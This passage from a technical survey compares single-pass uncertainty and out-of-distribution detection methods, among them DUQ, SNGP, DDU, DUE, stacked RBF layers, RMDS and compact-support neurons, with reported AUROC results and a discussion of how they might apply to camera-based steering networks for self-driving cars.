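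Residual networks make both bounds possible. Each block outputs x + g(x), its input plus a learned correction. Suppose the corrections for any two inputs differ by at most α times the distance between the inputs, with α below 1. Two inputs at distance D then leave the block at least (1 − α)D and at most (1 + α)D apart, because the corrections can change their distance by at most αD. Over B such blocks, the distance is multiplied by at least (1 − α)^B and at most (1 + α)^B.

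SNGP uses spectral normalisation to keep α small. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. After each training step, SNGP estimates this norm and scales the weights down if the estimate exceeds a chosen limit.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With ten blocks and α = 0.1, the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000) stay at least 349 units apart, but with α = 0.5 the guaranteed distance is just under 1. In practice, the limit may be too loose for the theorem to apply. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) needed a limit of 3 on CIFAR-10 to avoid a noticeable loss of accuracy. They also note that the network's steps for shrinking the image break the lower bound. A network that reduces 3,072 pixel values to 640 features can't keep all possible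 images apart, though it may separate the realistic ones.

The constraint still seems to help. In a toy problem in the 2021 paper, with two clusters of points in a plane, an unconstrained network squashed the plane almost onto a line, and a point far from both clusters landed on top of one of them. With residual connections and spectral normalisation, the point stayed away from both. Khanna, Ling and colleagues (2025) nevertheless describe both DUQ and SNGP as prone to feature collapse in *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, but they say this when introducing a rival method and don't test it.

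Liu and colleagues object to using DUQ's penalty on residual networks, because forcing the gradient of x + g(x) to 1 can push the correction g towards zero, so that the block just passes on its input. However, DUQ penalises the gradient of the final similarities rather than of each block, and its CIFAR-10 network, which was residual, still learned to classify.

SNGP's output layer is a Gaussian process, which predicts from an input's similarity to the training examples and gives a variance with each prediction. With a single noise-free training example at distance r in feature space, the variance is 1 − exp(−r²), which is 0 at the example, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.9999 at a distance of 3. The exact calculation is too slow for large datasets, so SNGP approximates it with 1,024 random cosine functions of the features, followed by a linear layer whose weights have a known uncertainty. It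 then averages the softmax over the spread of scores given by the variance, so a high variance pulls the class probabilities closer together.

Liu and colleagues tested each part of SNGP separately, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and the similar photographs of CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which, unlike AUROC, depends on the proportion of unfamiliar images. Softmax scored 0.835, spectral normalisation alone 0.859, the Gaussian process alone 0.887 and both together 0.905. DUQ scored 0.854. The Gaussian process output layer contributed more than the constraint on the features, which is mildly encouraging for a deep-RBF network without that constraint. SNGP took 6.25 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.91 for softmax and 38.1 for ten separately trained networks.

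### DDU fits the distances after training

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, asked whether a network needs a special output layer at all once its features are well behaved. Their method, DDU, works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation.
2. Pass the training images through it once, and compute the mean μ_k and covariance matrix Σ_k of the features z in each class.
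3. For a new image, add up the densities of these Gaussian distributions at its features, weighted by how common each class is.
4. If the total density is low, treat the image as unfamiliar. If it is high, use the softmax output, including its warning of ambiguity.

DDU is closer to a deep-RBF network than it looks. Apart from a constant for each class, the negative logarithm of one Gaussian density is half of

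(z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (z − μ_k),

which is the deep-RBF distance with p = 2, a prototype at μ_k and a matrix A_k chosen so that A_k A_kᵀ = Σ_k⁻¹. DDU calculates this matrix from the data instead of learning it through the loss. A feature that barely varies within a class gets a large weight, so an unusual value there raises the distance a lot. There are also no directions in which features can move without changing the distance, as there were in the digit classifiers with one or two columns.

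The calculation needs enough images to make the covariance matrix invertible. DeepNNCar's 4,200 training images give an average of 420 per steering class, so a matrix for more than 420 features would need some correction before it could be inverted.

Separating density from softmax also helps with ambiguous images. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that an image halfway between two of DUQ's prototypes seems far from both, so DUQ can't distinguish it from an unfamiliar one. Images that fall between neighbouring steering classes may have caused many of the model car's false alarms in the same way. In DDU, an ambiguous but familiar image can have a high density, while the softmax output shows that two classes are plausible.

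These are the AUROC values for networks trained on CIFAR-10, all with the same large residual feature extractor and averaged over 25 runs:

| Network | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.944 | 0.894 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 |
| Five softmax networks, averaged | 0.977 | 0.921 |

DDU did about as well as five networks with a fraction of the computation. DUQ did worse than softmax on both sets, although it had beaten softmax on house numbers in its own paper. The softmax network scored 0.944 here, compared with 0.906 in the DUQ paper, probably because its feature extractor was larger. So a method that beats softmax on a small network may not do so on a larger one.

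DDU also beat softmax on harder images, but neither did well. The test used a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and a deliberately difficult set of photographs from other classes. DDU reached an AUROC of 0.594 and softmax reached 0.507, while guessing would give 0.5.

The feature extractor has to suit the method. DDU had an AUROC of 0.517 on the same ImageNet test when it used VGG-16, a convolutional network without residual connections. In another test, the familiar images were digits and the unfamiliar ones were clothing. Their densities overlapped with features from VGG-16 or LeNet, but not with those from a residual network with spectral normalisation. DAVE-II is also a convolutional network without residual connections. Spectral normalisation could stop its layers from stretching distances but not from squeezing them, so an engineer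 would probably have to rebuild the controller with residual blocks to get DDU's benefits.

### A steering value with its own uncertainty

DUQ needs data divided into classes, and it becomes hard to train when there are many. Mukhoti and colleagues could not get it to converge on CIFAR-100. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) describes the same failure on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Replacing the gradient penalty with spectral normalisation fixed it, but results still varied widely between runs. Liu and colleagues, however, did train DUQ on CIFAR-100, reaching 78.5% accuracy.

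The moving-average prototypes are one likely cause. With 100 classes, a batch of 128 images contains only one or two from each, which makes the averages noisy. A full-size car might need 150 steering classes for smooth control, which would cause the same problem.

Regression predicts a continuous value, so it needs no classes. In 2021, van Amersfoort and colleagues presented DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), which puts a Gaussian process on the features, as SNGP does, but approximates it using a small number of learned points in feature space, called inducing points, that summarise the training set. Ten were enough for CIFAR-10, and training took 107 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 103 for softmax. For regression, the Gaussian process returns a predicted value and a variance, so a steering network built this way could output 1/r directly and reject an image when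 the variance is high.

The choice of approximation affects the variance far from the data. On a simple curve-fitting task with a gap in the data, SNGP's uncertainty in the gap was very high with 1,000 training examples, but with a million it was as low as on familiar inputs. DUE's uncertainty in the gap was high in both cases. Driving datasets are large enough for this to matter, since NVIDIA's 72 hours of recordings would contain about 7.8 million images at 30 per second.

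A Gaussian process doesn't prevent feature collapse, and its usual training objective makes the problem worse. Training minimizes this objective, which includes the log determinant of the matrix of similarities between training examples. For two examples with similarity k, ignoring noise, the determinant is 1 − k², which is smallest when the examples have identical features.

DUE counters this collapse with residual connections and spectral normalisation. An older method of the same kind separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.498 without them, which is chance, and 0.959 with them. The comparison replaced a plain network with a residual one, so it does not isolate the effect of the normalisation. A second older method scored 0.876 without them and 0.958 with them, which suggests that the severity of the collapse depends on the details of the method.

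In the regression test on real data, DUE used about 750 records to predict how much individual infants would benefit from a treatment, and referred the most uncertain 10% of cases to an expert. Its typical error on the remaining cases was 0.48, compared with 0.91 when it referred 10% at random. An ensemble of five other networks reached 0.76 with the same procedure. DUE's variance was therefore useful for deciding when to abstain, at least on a small tabular dataset.

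Regression would cause a problem at a fork in the road. If half the recordings turn left and half turn right, a Gaussian process predicts the average, which is straight ahead, and its variance stays low because the training data contains many forks. A softmax classifier over steering classes would choose one of the two turns, and its low confidence would indicate the ambiguity. A regression controller would need another way to detect it.

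### Dusk, rain and gradual change

Most of these tests compare two clearly different sets of images. But on the road the light fades slowly, and at some point the controller starts making mistakes. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) examined whether the uncertainty of such networks rises with their errors. It also used AUROC, but to measure how well uncertainty separates right from wrong predictions rather than familiar from unfamiliar images.

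They first corrupted CIFAR-10 images with noise, blur and other effects at five levels of severity. For driving they turned to segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. One test corrupted Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, in the same ways. The other used the CARLA simulator. The team trained the networks on midday scenes from four towns, then lowered the sun in small steps until it was below the horizon and increased the rain in four steps. The AUROC values over all levels were:

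| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted Cityscapes | CARLA, dusk and rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.782 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | did not converge | did not converge |

On the CARLA scenes, DDU did worse than guessing, meaning it tended to score wrongly labelled pixels as more familiar than correctly labelled ones. SNGP was the only one of the three methods to beat softmax on the other two datasets. Postels and colleagues say that SNGP beat softmax consistently, but it scored slightly lower than softmax on CARLA.

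This is consistent with DDU's success at detecting unfamiliar images. Mukhoti and colleagues found that DDU was better than softmax and SNGP at telling corrupted CIFAR-10 images from clean ones. On the same kind of images, it was the worst at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Features contain much information unrelated to whether a prediction is correct. At dusk, for example, every pixel of the road looks unusual, but the network may still correctly label it as road. SelfOracle's many alarms in moderate rain had the same cause. Postels and colleagues advise against relying only on feature distances or densities when the uncertainty has to reflect the chance of an error. This also applies to the reject output of a deep-RBF network.

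*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* (2021) reports much better results for DDU, which outperformed other well-known methods without losing accuracy. The paper used everyday photographs from Pascal VOC rather than driving scenes that slowly change, so the disagreement probably comes from the data shift, not segmentation itself.

The gradient penalty had helped DUQ to recognise house numbers as unfamiliar. But when Postels and colleagues trained DUQ on digits and tested it on rotated ones, a stronger penalty was associated with worse uncertainty estimates (correlation −0.83). An engineer therefore can't assume that one setting will suit both tasks.

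### Acting on uncertainty in recent driving systems

DUQ and DDU have since become standard baselines, and *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty in machine learning, includes both. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes single-pass methods as attractive when a system has to respond quickly, but repeats the warning that their reliability depends on the architecture and training choices.

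Two driving studies from 2025 measure uncertainty by the spread of a planner's candidate paths instead of by feature distances. *Centaur* (2025) tested switching the car to a fallback whenever its planner was uncertain. The fallback lowered the driving score whichever uncertainty measure triggered it. The best measure, which groups the candidate paths by direction and computes the entropy of the groups, identified only 62.8% of the planner's failures. A false alarm replaces a good plan with a worse one, so a fallback needs a more accurate trigger. Centaur instead briefly updates the planner on the scene in front of the car.

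*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) generates many possible paths for each scene in CARLA. A simple rule based on their spread raised the driving score slightly, by 1.7%, whereas Centaur's fallback lowered performance.

*Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a gentler response on a racing vehicle. A classifier predicts the layout of the road ahead, and the vehicle adjusts its speed according to how uncertain the prediction is. DeepNNCar could do the same with its reject output, slowing down as the output rises and stopping only near the threshold. A false alarm would then slow the car, and the camera would get more images of a line before the slower car reached it.

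## Stacked RBF layers on pretrained image features

DUQ, SNGP and DDU change the feature extractor or its training so that unfamiliar images keep unusual features. An engineer can instead use an extractor pretrained on a huge, varied set of images. In work presented at a computer-vision workshop in June 2025, Khanna and colleagues froze the weights of such an extractor and trained a small network of four or five RBF layers on its features, both to classify images and to reject unfamiliar ones.

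### How one class ends up at zero

A unit c in one of these layers responds to its input x with

s_c(x) = exp(−β_c · d_c(x)),

where d_c is the squared distance from x to the unit's centre. A small β_c makes the unit wide, so that it responds even to distant inputs. Each unit also has a learned list of numbers. The layer multiplies each list by its unit's response and adds up the results, and this sum is the next layer's input. The final layer has one unit per class, whose response is the confidence in that class. As in DUQ, the loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so the network can answer no to all of them.

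A single RBF layer rejects an input far from every centre because every unit's response is near zero. When Khanna and colleagues trained several layers by ordinary backpropagation, the network instead assigned distant inputs to one of the classes with high confidence.

For example, suppose the input is one number, with class A around 0 and class B around 3. The first layer needs only one unit, centred at 0 with β = 1. Its response is 1 for a typical A and 0.0001 for a typical B. The final layer can then classify both correctly by putting the centre for A at 1 and the centre for B at 0. But an input of 100 also gets a response of zero from the first layer, so the network labels it B with full confidence.

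Khanna and colleagues call B a zero-mapped class. The network has no units near B and assigns inputs to it only when no unit responds. The training loss doesn't penalise this, because the training set contains no inputs around 100.

### Passing the weak response on

Their remedy, the "depression mechanism", gives each layer a record of how weakly the earlier layers responded. Let m_ℓ be the strongest response in layer ℓ. The record starts at D_0 = 1, and each layer updates it:

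D_ℓ = m_ℓ · min(1, 1.05 · D_(ℓ−1)).

The next layer multiplies all its responses by min(1, 1.05 · D_ℓ), and the final layer does the same to its class outputs. So if an input is far from every unit in one layer, later layers can't restore high confidence.

In the example, a typical B input now gets a final output of at most 0.00013. The loss on that input rises from almost 0 to about 9, so training has to place a first-layer unit near B. The input of 100 is then far from both units, so both class outputs are zero.

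The factor 1.05 keeps D from shrinking with each layer for familiar inputs. If the strongest response is 0.96 in each of three layers, D stays at 0.96, but without the factor it would fall to 0.88. If the strongest response is only 0.5 in each layer, D still falls to 0.14.

This did not work either, because training made at least one unit in each layer so wide that it responded with nearly 1 to every input, which kept D close to 1. Khanna and colleagues therefore multiplied each response by β_c / β_init, where β_init is the value of β_c at the start of training. A unit whose squared width grows a hundredfold can then respond with at most 0.01, even at its centre.

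This penalty limits the response to a distant input, whatever widths the network learns. At squared distance d, the response is largest when β_c = 1/d, where it equals 0.37 / (β_init · d). As d grows, this limit falls to zero, and so do the class outputs. Like the theorem by Hein and colleagues about classic RBF networks, the limit applies to the input of the RBF layers, which is not the original image if a feature extractor comes first.

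### Handwritten digits without a feature extractor

Khanna and colleagues first tested the layers on raw MNIST pixels, using three layers of 200 units and a final layer of ten. The network classified more than 97.5% of the test digits correctly. A single layer of 1,000 Gaussian units had reached 96.4% in the 1998 comparison with LeNet-5, so stacking may have helped a little. Convolutional networks do better, reaching about 99%.

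The unfamiliar images were clothing from FashionMNIST and Japanese characters from KMNIST. The network separated each set from the digits with an AUROC of 0.95. On the usual reading of the published rates, a threshold that accepts 95% of the digits also accepts 32% of the clothing and 35% of the characters. *The Compact Support Neural Network* reports a higher AUROC, 0.989, for an ordinary convolutional softmax network on the same clothing images.

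More layers might have improved the features, but the depression mechanism makes deep stacks hard to train. Each layer multiplies the signal by a number that is usually below 1, so the gradient shrinks as it passes back. Khanna and colleagues name this training difficulty and the lack of convolutions as the most pressing problems.

### The same features with other scores

For harder images they used frozen extractors, including DINOv2 from Meta and CLIP from OpenAI. They expected these general-purpose models to show less feature collapse than ordinary classifiers, though they knew of no thorough study of this. They compared the RBF layers with other detectors on the same features. They called an unfamiliar set "near" if its images were similar to the familiar ones and "far" if not. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, for example, CIFAR-100 is near and handwritten digits are far.

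These are the AUROC values with DINOv2 (ImageNet-1K is the usual thousand-class ImageNet):

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked RBF layers | 0.960 | 0.976 | 0.788 | 0.926 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.867 | 0.903 | 0.678 | 0.730 |
| GEN (entropy of the softmax outputs) | 0.970 | 0.979 | 0.702 | 0.752 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.956 | 0.961 | 0.775 | 0.947 |
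| SHE (distance to a stored class pattern) | 0.976 | 0.987 | 0.836 | 0.941 |
| RMDS (relative Mahalanobis distance) | 0.983 | 0.992 | 0.838 | 0.963 |

The RBF layers beat softmax confidence here and in every other comparison. Khanna and colleagues conclude that RBF layers are inherently better than linear ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The GEN row weakens this conclusion, because GEN uses the outputs of the same kind of softmax classifier and still beat the RBF layers on CIFAR-10. The RBF layers clearly beat GEN on ImageNet-1K and on CLIP features.

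Rounding may also have hurt the softmax classifier, whose false positive rate was 100% in all but two of the 16 comparisons. That rate makes more sense if the threshold had to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images than if it had to accept 95% of the familiar ones. A softmax confidence very close to 1 rounds to exactly 1, and if more than 5% of unfamiliar images get that value, catching 95% of them means rejecting everything. Under the second definition, every unfamiliar image would have scored above the least confident 5% of familiar ones, which is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.90. The published code for the RBF layers outputs logarithms, which mostly avoid this rounding. If the digit experiment used the first definition, catching 95% of the clothing pictures meant rejecting about a third of the digits.

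RMDS beat the RBF layers in 14 of the 16 comparisons, and lost only with CIFAR-10 on CLIP features. It is calculated from the features of an already trained network, so an ordinary classifier with RMDS is also a single network that both predicts and rejects, with one pass through its layers and no special loss. SHE resembles a deep-RBF network more closely, since it measures the distance from an image's features to a stored pattern for its class. It also usually scored higher than the trained RBF layers.

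Depth seems to have contributed little. On CLIP features with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, going from one RBF layer to four raised the AUROC only slightly, whereas adding ReLU layers to a softmax classifier lowered it. The feature extractor mattered more. The RBF layers' AUROC on near images was 0.889 with a smaller ResNet18 extractor, compared with 0.960 with DINOv2.

Having too few units may also have limited the RBF layers' performance on ImageNet-1K, where each hidden layer had only 50 units for a thousand classes. The depression mechanism requires every familiar image to be near at least one unit, so each unit has to cover about 20 classes on average, along with whatever lies between them. Khanna and colleagues did not report results with more units.

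### RMDS and the features that all images share

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) introduced RMDS. This method computes the Mahalanobis distance MD_k(z) between the features z and the mean of each class k, as DDU does, but with one covariance matrix shared by all classes. It also fits a single Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring their classes, and computes the distance to it, MD_0(z). The score is the smallest value of MD_k(z) − MD_0(z) over the classes.

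Subtracting MD_0 helps when most features don't distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Suppose there are 500 such features. Together they add about 500 to every MD_k, and this amount typically varies by about 32 from one image to the next. If an unfamiliar image is four standard deviations from the class mean in one further feature, that adds only 16, which is easy to miss. The 500 features add nearly the same amount to MD_0 for the same image, so subtracting MD_0 removes most of the variation.

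Ren and colleagues saw this pattern with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one. Only about 120 directions in feature space separated the two sets, and the rest hid the difference. The subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.811. It helped less on pretrained networks fine-tuned on the familiar classes, and in one case it lowered the AUROC from 0.944 to 0.931.

RMDS also has a weakness that the AUROC values for ordinary photographs don't show. In the earlier example with two measurements, the class depended only on x₁, and the input (1, 1000) had an extreme value of x₂. The plain Mahalanobis distance from the nearer class is about a million for (1, 1000) and 0.11 for the ordinary input (1, 0). The relative distance is −0.89 for both, because x₂ cancels out. RMDS therefore discards the same information as a collapsed feature extractor would. If brightness varies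 equally in all steering classes, RMDS could fail to flag an image of a road that is far too dark.

### Nearest neighbours and the length of the features

The Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) dropped this assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. They stored the feature vectors of all the training images, scaled to length 1, and scored a new image by the distance from its scaled vector to the k-th nearest stored one. For CIFAR-10 they used k = 50. They set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, which requires no unfamiliar ones.

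With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the average AUROC over five unfamiliar sets was 0.946 for nearest neighbours, 0.909 for softmax confidence and 0.865 for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance did better than nearest neighbours on house numbers (0.978 against 0.955) but much worse on photographs of places (0.696 against 0.899).

Part of this unevenness may come from the length of the feature vectors. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested 44 networks trained on ImageNet. In many of them, the lengths varied far more than a Gaussian with a shared covariance matrix allows, and images with short feature vectors got small Mahalanobis distances whether or not the images were familiar. Black or single-colour pictures often produce short vectors, which explains why the method sometimes accepted them.

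This is the same fault that might let DeepNNCar steer on a nearly black image. Müller and Hein corrected it by scaling the features to length 1 before computing the means and the covariance matrix. They also ran 17 tests with simple artificial images, counting a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of them. One network failed ten tests before the change and none afterwards. These are the average shares of unfamiliar photographs that got through when each detector accepted 95% of familiar ones:

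| Detector | Unfamiliar images accepted, average of 44 networks |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 52.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.5% |
| RMDS | 41.8% |
| RMDS, features scaled to length 1 | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance, features scaled to length 1 | 34.9% |

RMDS has almost no advantage over the plain distance here, so its strong results on DINOv2 and CLIP may not hold for other extractors. The best method in the table accepts more than a third of the unfamiliar images, but only 17.7% with the best network.

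*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix instead of the features. On four near tests with a ResNet18, this raised the average AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 0.688 to 0.798. The paper reports that it can also improve RMDS.

### Neurons that output exactly zero

An exponential unit's response shrinks with distance but never quite reaches zero. Barbu and Mou designed a neuron that does reach it. Leaving out the optional bias, its output is

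f(x) = max(0, α(R − ‖x‖² − ‖w‖²) + 2w · x),

where w is the neuron's list of weights, R is a learned constant and α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 0 this is an ordinary ReLU neuron. At α = 1 it becomes max(0, R − ‖x − w‖²), which is exactly zero outside a ball around w. Mathematicians call this compact support. For any α above zero, the neuron responds only inside a ball centred at w/α with squared radius

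R + ‖w‖² · (1/α² − 1).

If R and ‖w‖ are both 1, the radius is 10 at α = 0.1, 2 at α = 0.5 and 1 at α = 1.

A layer of these neurons feeds a linear output layer with no bias. If the features lie outside every ball, all the neurons output zero, so the class scores are exactly zero and softmax gives every class the same probability. This rules out a zero-mapped class, meaning one that scores highest when every neuron outputs zero.

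The guarantee covers the features that enter the compact-support layer. Barbu and Mou acknowledge that the layers before it are ordinary, so a strange image can still produce features that fall inside a ball and get a confident wrong label.

A silent neuron also passes back no gradient, so training from scratch at α = 1 is difficult. Barbu and Mou start with a trained ordinary network and raise α slowly, which shrinks the balls around the data, and stop while the error on validation images is still acceptable. They compared the result with other single networks, using a ResNet-18 extractor for their own. AUROC is the average over three unfamiliar sets:

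| Network | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 6.0% | 0.865 | 26.2% | 0.766 |
| Exponential RBF layer | 18.4% | 0.777 | 50.2% | 0.671 |
| DUQ | 6.7% | 0.859 | 31.6% | 0.737 |
| SNGP | 6.4% | 0.891 | 26.3% | 0.768 |
| Compact-support layer | 6.2% | 0.879 | 24.5% | 0.805 |

The compact-support network improved on softmax by 0.014 and 0.039, a modest gain for a network with an exact guarantee. Most unfamiliar images probably land inside the balls or close to them, where the guarantee doesn't help. The exponential RBF layer had a high error rate even on its training images, so Barbu and Mou think training got stuck. Gradually raising α avoided this.

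### A distance score for a steering network

Khanna and colleagues tested their layers only on image classification, and none of the distance scores or compact-support networks described here controlled a vehicle in its published tests. Burruss and colleagues compared their deep-RBF network with a VAE, but not with a distance score on the softmax controller's features, which would have shown whether the car needed an RBF layer.

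The group could have fitted a Mahalanobis score with little computation by passing the 4,200 training images through the finished softmax controller, computing the mean features of each steering class, and estimating one covariance matrix from all the images together. Sharing one matrix avoids DDU's problem of having too few images per class. A nearest-neighbour score doesn't need classes, so a car using it could keep the original DAVE-II and its continuous steering.

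Memory would matter more on a full-size car. NVIDIA's 72 hours of driving contain 7.8 million images. Storing 512 features for each image would take about 16 gigabytes, while a covariance matrix for 512 features takes about one megabyte.

The gain over softmax confidence might still be small. The best results in this line of work come from extractors that are far larger than DAVE-II and were trained on very large image collections. When Ren and colleagues trained a network only on CIFAR-10, RMDS separated CIFAR-10 images from the similar images of CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.897, compared with 0.893 for softmax confidence. A controller trained on recordings of a single track would probably have even less varied features.
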